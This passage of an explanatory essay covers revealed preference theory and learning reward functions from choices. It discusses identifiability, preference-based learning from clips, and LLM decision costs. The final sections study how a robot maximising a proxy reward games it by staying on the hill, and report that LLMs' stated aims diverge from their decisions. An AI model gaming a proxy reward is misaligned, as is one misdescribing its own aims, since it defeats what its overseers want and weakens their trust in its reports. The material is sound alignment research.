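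If people work this way too, then a choice may not even show an overall preference. The pull of the second Pringle isn't enjoyment, so it doesn't belong in r, and it isn't a belief about the future, so it doesn't belong in V. We could still count it by defining Q to include whatever moves a person to act. Every choice would then agree with Q by definition, but Q would no longer represent how that person ranks her options.

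### Could a preference be nothing more than a choice?

Even if a person never made mistakes or gave in to temptation, we could ask whether saying that she prefers tea to coffee describes something in her mind or only sums up what she does.

"Overall preference" here means what Hausman calls a total comparative evaluation. He thinks that when we say someone has such a preference, we are describing something in her mind. He argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Tony and Vincent made the same choice with opposite preferences, so the choice can't be the preference. We can work out what Tony prefers from his choice if we know what he believes, or what he believes if we know what he prefers, but we can't work out either from his choice alone.

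Asking him doesn't avoid this problem. Hausman notes that even to infer what Amy believes from what she says, we have to assume that she wants to tell the truth.

He also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter's preference for one candidate over another explains how she votes, though no single voter chooses who wins. Game theory also requires players to rank outcomes that depend on what somebody else does. And if people had preferences only about the options in front of them, the only explanation of a person's choice would be that she chose what she preferred. To say more, economists have to explain her preference between actions by her preferences about their consequences and her beliefs about how likely those consequences are.

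Beck sets out a related objection that a preference can't cause a choice if the two are the same thing. Beck's ordering falafel can't be the reason Beck ordered falafel. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can show that many separate events fit one pattern, without citing a cause. If someone has ordered the vegetarian dish a hundred times, it is informative to learn that tonight's falafel fits that pattern. Vredenburgh later argued, in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024), that patterns of choice can sometimes explain causally as well, for example when a person's surroundings cause much of what she does.

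Thoma (2020) answers the argument from belief in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepting that economists must take account of what people believe, but only when they describe the options. If Tony thinks that Vesuvio is closed, we should not include Vesuvio among his options. Once we have listed the options as he sees them, his preference can still be just what he chooses.

Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice. Vincent chooses Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, and Tony chooses it when he thinks he couldn't have gone to Vesuvio. Nobody could see this difference by watching them walk through the door, but Samuelson wanted to rely on what people can see. The objection succeeds against Samuelson but is weaker against Thoma, who already accepts that economists can't avoid mentioning the mind and says only that a preference is not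 itself a state of mind. Hausman allows that she can leave it to others to explain how we find out what people believe.

Thoma (2021) also makes her own argument against Hausman's view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. She describes a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give the woman a consistent ranking, we have to treat coffee on a relaxed day and coffee before a meeting as different options. We may also have to specify whether she is running late and whether there will be enough coffee left for her flatmate. Decision theory needs a ranking of options that include every detail that might affect her choice.

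Hardly anyone has attitudes towards options that detailed. The woman likes the taste of coffee and wants to be calm for her meeting, and those two facts are enough to explain what she does. Thoma concludes that we should treat the detailed ranking as a summary of her choices and use it to infer the simpler attitudes she does have. Another advantage is that the same theory can cover choices people make from habit, impulse or a sense of duty, as well as those of rats and pigeons, without any claim about what goes on inside the chooser.

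In the earlier formula, the taste of coffee belongs in r, and the calmer meeting she expects from tea belongs in V. Thoma treats only the total, Q, as a mere summary of behavior, so her proposal allows that intrinsic preferences are in the mind.

Hausman agrees that nobody has a complete ranking of such detailed options. He treats the ranking as an idealisation, harmless as long as it includes the details that matter for the choice we want to explain. To explain the woman's drinks, we need to mention her nerves but not her flatmate. He adds that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. Someone who has watched her drink coffee on relaxed days and tea on stressful ones will be surprised when she drinks tea on a relaxed day because she has a sore throat.

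The point about sore throats shows that Thoma's approach needs idealisation too. But it doesn't quite answer her complaint that Hausman credits people with attitudes they don't have. His better answer is that we can credit people with rough attitudes and refine those attitudes only as far as we need.

Hausman further questions what Thoma means by choosing. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If a preference required an actual choice, he would have no preference between them, which is absurd. If never having chosen the flakes when toast was available were enough for him to prefer the toast, then by the same reasoning he would also prefer the flakes. So a preference has to be what he *would* choose if he believed he had both options. Hausman says such a disposition, which depends on a belief, is a preference in the mental sense after all.

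Guala disagrees with both of them. He agrees with Hausman that a preference is a disposition to choose that depends on belief, but denies that this disposition has to be mental. We can know that a vase is fragile without knowing what would happen inside the glass when it broke. In the same way, we can know that Tony is disposed to avoid pepperoni pizza without knowing why. After the pizza once made him sick, he refused it first on a gut feeling, then because he remembered being ill, and then out of habit, but he had the same preference each time.

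Guala's most persuasive case is a hiring committee. Its three members rank the candidates differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. A person comparing three cars on comfort, speed and price might go round in the same circle if she took them two at a time and always chose the one that was better on two of the three counts. Her circle comes from a mental shortcut, and getting her to think harder might cure it. The committee has no mind of its own, so its circle would remain, however hard its members thought, until somebody changed the voting rules. In another of Guala's examples, researchers gave hermit crabs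 electric shocks and found that the crabs were slower to leave a good shell than a poor one.

Hausman accepts the criticism and now says that his account covers only human preferences, and that preferences in committees, animals or robots have a different basis. This is a real concession, because economists also apply the theory of choice to things other than people. But it doesn't support the view that *human* preferences are only patterns of behavior. Others would still treat preferences as mental states but broaden what counts as mental. Dietrich and List (2015), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists take to be real though nobody can see them. Beck argues that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in producing behavior, we can talk about preferences without knowing how the brain works. That would give us most of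 the generality that Thoma wants.

Erik Angner's objection in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) concerns how much thinking a preference requires. Hausman had written that the only plausible way to reach a complete and consistent ranking is to weigh all the competing considerations. As Hausman reports it, Angner replied that economists don't describe people as doing this and that cognitive science has more or less refuted the idea that they do. The founders of modern economic theory also refused to say where preferences come from. If preferences required exhaustive weighing, hardly anyone would have any.

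Hausman says he never meant this, though he admits that some of what he wrote invited that reading. He thinks nobody has a perfect ranking, because forming one would take an impossible amount of thought, and that a person may arrive at a total evaluation carelessly or on a whim. He accepts that economists such as Samuelson treated preferences as having no psychology behind them, but he thinks they were wrong. Once that reading of Hausman is set aside, he and Angner disagree little about how people choose. They still disagree about whether economists need any definition of preference, and Angner thinks they don't.

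### Predicting what someone would do instead

Both Thoma and Hausman end up discussing what a person would choose, not only what she has chosen. One proposal, *conditional revealed preference*, requires any claim about what somebody values to predict what she would do in circumstances quite different from her own, where she knew other things or expected other people to behave differently.

Dana's neighbour also says he would rather live in Maine but stays in New York. If Dana's employer lets her work from anywhere, we expect her to leave. If the neighbour's employer does the same and he stays, we should look for another reason, such as his children's school. If we find none, and he turns down every offer that would let him go, then Landsburg may be right about him. The proposal thus lets us take what people say seriously and still find out that some of them are wrong.

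It also helps where one person's choice makes little difference. Yvain had mentioned people who say they care about the environment and then pollute it. A reader objected that no one person's pollution ruins the environment, so someone can pollute without being a hypocrite. In a similar example from Guala, neither Tony nor Vincent gives money towards a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to take place but thinks nobody else will pay, while Vincent hates Christmas fairs. If all their neighbours promised to contribute, Tony might give something, but Vincent still wouldn't.

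To predict that Tony will contribute, we need to know his preferences, what he believes about his neighbours and how he responds to a promise. So we can test a claim about his values only as part of a wider account of how he thinks and acts. This supports Hausman's argument that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows a good deal about beliefs. This approach is also more practical than asking what Tony would want if he knew everything. Nobody can work that out, and the answer wouldn't tell us what he will do after learning one new fact.

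The proposal can even make some progress with weakness of will. Suppose somebody forced Ray to give up cigarettes for a year and forced a keen runner to give up running. At the end, we might expect Ray to be grateful and not start again, and the runner to be furious and go straight out for a run. That would suggest that smoking was not what Ray most wanted. But many people who give up a drug go back to it long after withdrawal ends. If Ray did, we could say either that he had preferred smoking all along or that he had given in again.

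The woman with the television is harder still. We could say that she changed her mind after the first episode, or that she kept her original view and failed to act on it. If we fill in the details carefully, both descriptions can predict the same viewing in every circumstance we think of. But what she says during the second episode may help us tell them apart, since she should say she is glad she carried on if she changed her mind, and that she ought to have stopped if she gave in. Her answer wouldn't be conclusive, but an economist who accepts only choices as evidence has no reason to ask her.

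## Working back from choices to intrinsic preferences

Alice's assistant can tell from her choices which dinner has the higher Q, but to find her a better dinner it has to work out r, her enjoyment alone. Machine learning researchers call working out a reward function from someone's observed behavior *inverse reinforcement learning*. This is hard even if the person never makes a mistake, because many reward functions lead to the same choices.

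### Two women with the same totals

Erin enjoys vegetables at 6.5 and ice cream at 5. She has Alice's discount factor of 0.9 and expects every day from tomorrow on to be worth 2 whatever she eats, so V is 20 after either dinner. Vegetables total 6.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 24.5 and ice cream totals 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, the same as Alice's totals. An observer who could measure how strongly each woman preferred the vegetables overall would find no difference, although Alice prefers the taste of ice cream and Erin that of vegetables.

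We can turn Alice's rewards into Erin's by giving every situation a number Φ (phi), which researchers call its *potential*, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. In this example, the potential is 5 when Alice has the better health that vegetables bring, and 0 otherwise. Eating the vegetables then gives an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which raises its reward from 2 to 6.5. On each healthy day afterwards, the added amount is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, which lowers the reward from 2.5 to 2. Erin's rewards therefore replace the half point a day that Alice got from good health with more enjoyment of the vegetables' taste.

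Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding rewards in this way never changes which policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is best. The additions cancel over time because whatever Alice gains on entering a situation, she gives back on leaving it, with the same discount. Only the potential of her starting situation remains, and that is the same whatever she does next.

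The theorem is useful to people who design reward functions by hand. They often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, which is called *reward shaping*. Ng and his co-authors traced some well-known bugs in such programs to extra rewards that did not follow the theorem's recipe. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, no other addition is safe unless the designer knows more about the environment. The theorem also implies a problem for Alice's assistant. Because adding potentials doesn't change behavior, the assistant can't tell from what Alice does which potentials are already in her rewards.

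### Changing what follows from dinner

The assistant can make progress by changing a food's consequences but not the food itself. Suppose it offers both women an ice cream that tastes the same but is as healthy as vegetables. Alice takes it, because it totals 27.5 for her. Erin doesn't care about the health benefit, so the new ice cream still totals 23 for her and she keeps eating vegetables, as Bob would.

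The recipe no longer hides the difference, because potentials depend on the situation a person ends up in. Now that ice cream also leads to good health, the recipe would have to add 4.5 to its score too. Erin's fixed scores of 6.5 and 5 matched Alice's choices only while vegetables were the only food that led to good health. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out every change to a reward function that leaves the best policies the same. It cites earlier researchers who found less ambiguity when they combined someone's behavior across several tasks.

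Some ambiguity remains even then. Imagine a woman who gets 4.5 points of pleasure from becoming healthy, by whatever route, and is correspondingly upset if she loses her health, but enjoys healthy days no more than other days. She would act like Alice in every environment. We had the same freedom in scoring the improving life. The assistant doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity, since both women would want the healthy ice cream.

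The assistant does need to consider what Alice believes. She responds to the consequences she expects, so the assistant will learn nothing from offering her a healthier ice cream unless she knows it is healthier.

### How much the future counts

Suppose the assistant also doesn't know Alice's discount factor. It can then explain her choice of vegetables, by the same margin of 1.5 points, in several ways:

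| Discount factor | Ice cream now | Vegetables now | Value after ice cream | Value after vegetables | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 23 and 24.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 13 and 14.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 6.5 | ignored | ignored | 5 and 6.5 |

Three women all choose vegetables over ice cream. The first has a strong taste for ice cream but is patient, the second is less patient but has only a weak taste for ice cream, and the third cares only about tonight and likes vegetables better.

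Economists face this problem whenever they study decisions with delayed effects. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that, without further restrictions, any discount factor can fit the data if we adjust how much we assume the person enjoys each option. Economists usually pick a plausible number, such as 0.95. This is risky because estimates of the discount factor vary a great deal across groups of people and kinds of choice.

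A better approach is to find something that affects future benefits but not present ones, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. For example, the price at which a student can later resell a textbook doesn't affect how useful the book is this term. If a higher resale price makes her much more willing to buy the book, she gives the future a good deal of weight.

The assistant could do something similar by delaying the health benefit. If the extra half point a day began four days later than Alice had thought, she would switch to ice cream. The woman with a discount factor of 0.8 gives up less pleasure by eating vegetables, so she would not switch until the delay reached seven days, and the woman who cares only about tonight would never switch.

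Abbring and Daljord proved that a single exclusion restriction is generally not enough to determine the discount factor, although economists had often assumed it was. If we leave aside values close to 1, the restriction narrows the possibilities to a finite list. The list may contain more than one number because the discount factor affects both the weight a person gives to the future and how good she expects that future to be, so the equation for it can have several solutions. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity permanently, only one solution remains. In others, a further restriction may rule out the wrong ones.

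Some people are also biased towards the present, giving everything after today a lower weight on top of the ordinary discount for each day. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that economists need at least two exclusion restrictions to find both this weight and the daily discount.

### When the chooser makes mistakes

Alice and Erin always do what they think is best, but many people don't. Ray smokes although he thinks he ought to quit. To infer Ray's preferences from his choices, we need to know how well he pursues what he wants.

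Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behavior, including all the person's biases and lapses. They then ask whether someone who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could work out both parts. Applied to Ray, all of the following explanations fit:

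- Ray wants to quit, but he often gives in to a craving.
- Ray wants to smoke, and he is good at getting what he wants.
- Ray wants nothing at all, and smoking is simply what he does.
- At every moment, Ray wants to do exactly what he is doing.
- At every moment, Ray wants to do anything except what he is doing, and he always picks the option he likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the behavior whatever the reward function is. Watching Ray in more situations wouldn't help, since the observer already knows what he would do in all of them. That makes this problem worse than the one with Alice and Erin, which changing the menu could solve.

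Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the silly ones, because they are also simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. The program only has to describe Ray's behavior and add a line or two to say that he wants whatever he is doing. A believable explanation also has to specify when his judgement fails and by how much.

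Those details can be very specific. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for various goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include both facts.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that believable explanations are always more complex than silly ones, and they support this with examples like these. They also admit that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the believable explanation was the shortest. Their argument about opposites doesn't rely on the conjecture or the examples. If we take any believable account of Ray and reverse both everything he wants and how his planner responds to what he wants, the behavior is the same and the program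 is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether Ray wants something or wants to avoid it.

We nevertheless manage to understand each other. If Ray throws away a packet of cigarettes, buys another an hour later and swears at himself, most of us would conclude that he wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann think we can do this because we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Alice's assistant would need some too. An economist who takes it for granted that people choose what they most want is already using a very strong one.

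### Three ways to judge a clip

Researchers often show people two short clips of a robot or a game and ask which they prefer, instead of watching how people live. Each clip is a partial trajectory because it ends before the future has played out. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that this method may need weaker assumptions than inverse reinforcement learning, because the viewer sees both what the robot did and what happened, and can judge whether the result was what she wanted.

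The researchers still have to assume something about how she judges. They usually give each clip a score and suppose that the clip with the higher score is more likely to win. In the standard formula, two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives a clip a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. The formula allows for careless answers, but it works only if the score measures what the viewer cares about. Researchers have proposed three scores:

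- The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- The *cumulative advantage* measures how close each step came to the best available one. A best possible step scores 0 and any other step scores less. The same quantity with the sign reversed is called *regret*.
- The *bootstrapped return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value that the viewer attaches to the situation where it stops.

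We can treat Alice's dinner as a clip with one step. Ice cream has a partial return of 5, and vegetables have 2. Vegetables have a cumulative advantage of 0 because they are her best option, and ice cream has −1.5. The bootstrapped return, with her usual discount, is 24.5 for vegetables and 23 for ice cream. If Alice chose vegetables, a learner that assumed she judged by partial return would have to conclude that she enjoyed them more.

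Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a more dramatic example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car about to crash swerves and is only scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. Most viewers would presumably prefer the second, which also ranks higher on both of the other scores.

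Cumulative advantage measures how good the decisions were, while bootstrapped return measures how things turned out and where they seem to be heading. The two often agree, and in Alice's case both put vegetables ahead by 1.5 points. They can disagree when luck plays a part. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so a clip of someone buying a winning ticket has a poor cumulative advantage but an excellent bootstrapped return. The two measures can also disagree when the clips start from different positions. A chess player who defends a hopeless position perfectly has a better cumulative advantage than one who wastes half of a winning lead, but the second player may still end in the better position.

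### The treasure at the end of the row

The scores also differ in how they handle a viewer's false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a viewer who wants a robot to reach treasure as quickly as possible. In clip A the robot takes one step to the left, and in clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. The viewer may believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

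Suppose the robot is in the second of six cells in a row and the treasure is in the sixth. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. Clip A ends with the robot in the first cell, and clip B ends with it in the fourth. Someone who doesn't believe the row wraps around thinks the robot is five steps from the treasure after clip A and two after clip B. Someone who believes it wraps around thinks the robot is only one step away after clip A.

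| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, no belief in wrapping | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, belief in wrapping | 0 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, no belief in wrapping | 4 | 6 |
| Bootstrapped return, belief in wrapping | 8 | 6 |

Partial return favours clip A whatever the viewer believes, because clip A is shorter. The other two scores favour A if the viewer believes in wrapping and B otherwise.

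Now suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, and the robot knows this, but the viewer wrongly believes it does. If the robot assumes that she judges by cumulative advantage and knows the grid as well as it does, it can't explain her preference for the left. It concludes that something good is there, and may keep pushing against the left-hand wall. If it instead assumes that she judges by bootstrapped return, it can attribute her choice to an optimistic V for the first cell. The robot then learns that she wants the treasure, but it ignores her advice about how to get there.

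The robot can separate r from V because the viewer's V applies only to the last cell of a clip, while r applies to what happens on the way there. If two clips end in the same cell, V adds the same amount to both, so only r can make a difference. This is the isolation test applied to clips instead of dinners.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this in a simulation with two imaginary people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 cells. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. Both chose between clips three cells long, using bootstrapped return with some randomness. The learning program recovered the same reward function from either person's choices. To make the task harder, Marklund and Van Roy left out all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell, and the program then needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to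 a tenth of the gap between the best and worst cells. It learned more slowly when V was larger, and faster when all the clips ended in the same place.

### What the theorem requires

The simulation worked because the simulated people followed the formula. Marklund and Van Roy also proved an *alignment theorem*, which gives conditions under which the method recovers what someone wants. The theorem assumes two axioms.

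The first axiom requires that some reward function rank whole futures, and gambles between them, the way the person does, with a higher expected total always better in the long run.

The second axiom connects the person's preferences between clips to her preferences between whole futures. She must have a single set of beliefs about how events unfold after a clip stops. She must prefer one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the first clip followed by what she expects next to the second clip followed by what she expects next. Her beliefs can be false, but they must imply that where the robot starts makes no difference to how often it visits each place in the long run.

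If both axioms hold, some combination of r and V fits all her choices between clips, and in any combination that fits, r ranks whole futures correctly. The learner doesn't have to check whether V was accurate, because it can discard V and use r with better information about the world.

These conditions are demanding. Alice's enjoyment of a treat may depend on how her health turns out, and the first axiom allows for that only if each situation's description includes everything that affects her enjoyment. Someone who learns how the grid works by watching the clips doesn't have a single view of the future, which is one reason Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain. The long-run condition excludes a viewer who thinks one wrong turn would trap the robot forever while another would leave it free.

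The second axiom is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. Under it, the viewer can be wrong about the world but can't choose against her own ranking. If Ray prefers a clip of someone smoking because he has a craving, the theorem doesn't guarantee that r will show that he wants to quit.

### How people actually judge

A learner that uses the wrong score can learn the wrong reward function even from unlimited data. Marklund and Van Roy worked out when each score succeeds:

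| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Succeeds | Can fail | Succeeds |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Bootstrapped return | Can fail | Can fail | Succeeds |

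Bootstrapped return can account for people who judge by partial return, because the two are the same when V is 0 everywhere. The results for cumulative advantage follow from the rule for potentials. The advantage of a step is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the state it started from. This is the original reward with V as the potential, so a learner can safely use it as a reward, as long as the person who calculated it was right about where each step leads.

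The bottom left entry matters most in practice, because partial return was the usual assumption for years. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues proved that when the clips are single moves from a shared starting point, a learner that assumes partial return recovers V and labels it r. Both clips have the same reward at the start, so the viewer's choice depends only on how promising the two end points look. An agent that pursues V as if it were r can do a great deal of damage.

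An early sign of this came in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues popularised the partial return score by training programs on people's choices between clips. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the learned reward functions reflected rewards that people were anticipating, which should not have happened if the viewers had judged only what was in each clip.

Knox and colleagues tested this directly by teaching a delivery-van game to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The van moved around a grid of 100 cells, and most steps cost a dollar or two. It earned 50 dollars at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. After playing, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the rules, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

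Knox and colleagues first looked at pairs in which the rewards within the clips differed by a fixed amount. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. The researchers then measured how well each score predicted the choices, using an error measure on which lower is better and a coin toss gets 0.69. Partial return got 0.62 and regret got 0.57. These errors correspond roughly to giving each actual choice a probability of 50% for the coin toss, 54% for partial return and 57% for regret.

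Regret clearly predicts choices better than partial return, although neither predicts individual choices very well. With few preferences to learn from, programs built assuming regret also reached near-perfect play more often than those built assuming partial return, though both reached it with more data.

Knox and colleagues proved that partial return has a further weakness in tasks that can end early. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 points to every step, each step earns a point, and the robot does best by never reaching the goal. The extra points cancel whenever we compare clips of the same length, so we can't use such comparisons to tell the two reward functions apart.

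Their experiment is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but not that they judge by regret rather than by bootstrapped return. The van's movements involved no chance, so the two scores differed only in how they treated its starting position, and the main analysis combined the starting position with the final one. The players had also learned the rules before judging any clips. To test whether a learner can cope with people's false beliefs, researchers would have to mislead some players, for instance by telling half of them that the van could drive off one side of the map and return on the other.

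### Measuring beliefs separately

The simplest way to find out what Alice expects from vegetables may be to ask her. Suppose she says they will improve her future by an amount worth 4.5 points tonight. If she prefers vegetables overall by 1.5 points, we can subtract the 4.5 points and conclude that she intrinsically prefers ice cream by 3 points. Bob expects no future benefit from vegetables and prefers them overall by 3 points, so his intrinsic preference for them must also be 3 points.

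In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to large language models. They gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain disease. Separately, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral would best explain the model's decisions.

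Unless we know the probabilities a model assigned, its diagnosis tells us little about how bad it considers each kind of error. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease when it could have ruled it out. If it gave the disease a probability of 20%, the diagnosis makes sense only if the model considers a missed case at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it gave a probability of 60%, the diagnosis makes sense even if the model considers a false alarm up to 1.5 times as bad as a missed case.

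Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025 and since superseded. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Combined with the reported probabilities, the calculated costs matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers asked each model what costs it would use, the stated costs matched only 24% to 58% of the decisions.

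This comparison somewhat favours the calculated costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the tests, which makes their decisions easy to match. Still, the gap is large, which is a reason not to rely on a model's own description of its aims.

The method assumes that the probabilities a model reports are the ones that guide its decisions. When Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratios changed by no more than 2.5%, so small reporting errors matter little. It would be a bigger problem if a reported probability had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

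Yamin and colleagues also found that a model's beliefs and costs could change together. When they included the correct probability in the question, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. They had predicted how much each model would improve if better probabilities changed only its beliefs, and these predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they allowed the costs to change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75. So telling a model the odds may also change how it weighs the outcomes, and something similar could happen if the assistant asked Alice about her health just before dinner.

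Even an accurate measure of how strongly the model prefers to avoid each error would only partly reveal its intrinsic preferences. A missed diagnosis is bad mainly because of what happens to the patient afterwards, so the preference against it already reflects beliefs about how the disease develops and whether another doctor will catch it. To separate out those beliefs, a researcher would have to ask the model about them too, and then work out how strongly it prefers to avoid pain, disability and death.

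## What happens when an agent is rewarded for means as if they were ends

When Alice's assistant mistook her for someone who enjoys vegetables, each dinner scored 3 points less than it could have. Marklund and colleagues give an example where the same kind of mistake makes an agent do as badly as possible. This refutes the hopeful view that an agent rewarded for reaching a means should at least set off in the right direction, since people value a means because it leads to something good.

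### The robot on the hill

We can illustrate the example's three abstract states with a robot that delivers parcels. While it waits at the depot, it gets no reward, and each minute there is a 1% chance that an order arrives. To fill the order, the robot spends a minute climbing a steep hill, which wears out its motors and has a reward of −1. It then delivers the parcel, which has a reward of 100, and goes back to the depot to wait again. The climb is a means to the delivery, which is the end. The robot can also ignore orders or stop on the hill for any length of time.

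Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. On average, a robot that fills every order waits for 100 minutes, climbs for one and delivers for one. It earns 99 points every 102 minutes, or about 0.97 a minute, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to climb the hill and stay there, which averages −1.

Suppose the owner notices that good things happen soon after the robot climbs the hill, so she gives it 5 points for each minute there. The robot now maximises a *proxy* reward function, which stands in for what she wants. Under the proxy, a robot that keeps delivering earns 105 points every 102 minutes, or about 1.03 a minute, while one that stays on the hill earns 5 a minute. The robot therefore climbs the hill and stays there, and its average under the true reward function is −1 a minute.

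The robot can spend every minute on the hill but only about one minute in a hundred delivering, so a point for being on the hill counts for about as much as a hundred points for a delivery. If being on the hill earns 5 points, the owner would have to raise the reward for a delivery above 505 points before the robot went back to work.

### How much conflation it takes

The owner has used as her reward function something that partly expresses the value function, which is what Marklund and colleagues call *conflation*. In their definition, a proxy reward function r̂ conflates r and V to degree β (beta) if

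c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

- β is a number above 0 and no higher than 1. If it is 1, the proxy amounts to V, and the closer it is to 0, the closer the proxy is to r.
- c is any positive number and k is any number. They are there because doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

To find β for the robot, we need V. Without discounting, the rewards from any state onwards can add up to infinity, so Marklund and colleagues count only how far each reward is above or below the best possible average, which is 0.97 per minute here. A robot at the depot waits about 100 minutes before it can climb and falls 0.97 behind that average each minute, so V is about 97 higher on the hill than at the depot. A robot making a delivery earns 99 more than the average and then returns to the depot, so V is about 99 higher when making a delivery than at the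 depot. Only the differences matter, so we can set V at the depot to 0.

| | Reward r | Value V | Proxy with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hill | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Delivery | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The proxy in the last column is 97% reward and 3% value. It is almost the same as r at the depot and for a delivery, but on the hill it is 1.9 where r is −1. Under this proxy, a robot gets 1.9 a minute by staying on the hill and 1.0 by continuing to deliver, so it stays. The two policies score equally when the hill gives about 0.99 a minute, at a β of about 0.0203. The owner's 5 points correspond to a β of about 0.06.

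Raising the stakes makes the robot more sensitive to the mistake:

| Reward for a delivery (M) | Chance of an order each minute (ε) | Best average | V on the hill | The robot stays if β is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.97 | 97 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.997 | 997 | 0.0020 |

As a rule of thumb, the break-even β is a little over ε + 1/M. When deliveries are rarer and more valuable, V on the hill is larger, so a smaller share of it outweighs the −1. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem shows that, in the three-state example, however small β is, an agent that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

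### What a learner infers from short clips

A program that learns the reward function from the owner's choices between clips can make the same mistake. By Marklund and colleagues' second theorem, if each pair of clips shows single moves from the same starting point, a learner that assumes she judges by partial return will recover V instead of r.

In one pair of clips, the robot starts at the depot and either goes to the hill or stays where it is. The owner prefers the hill by 97 points because of what she expects to happen next. In another pair, the robot starts on the hill and either delivers or stays, and she prefers the delivery by 2 points. The learner treats both preferences as differences in reward, so it assigns rewards of 0 to the depot, 97 to the hill and 99 to the delivery. These are the numbers in the V column, so β is 1. A robot that maximises these rewards will stay on the hill,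 which earns 97 a minute, rather than deliver, which earns 1.9 a minute.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, which no real dataset has, and a chain of comparisons linking every state to every other. Someone who prefers the hill to the depot by 97 points would almost never choose the depot clip, so the learner could hardly tell whether the gap was 97 or 20. But it doesn't need to get that gap right. As long as it gets the 2-point gap between the hill and the delivery right, the robot will stay on the hill if the learner gives the hill just 0.02 points more than the depot.

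In the extended version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues prove the result for any V, accurate or not. If the owner has false beliefs about what follows from climbing the hill, the learner copies those into the reward function too.

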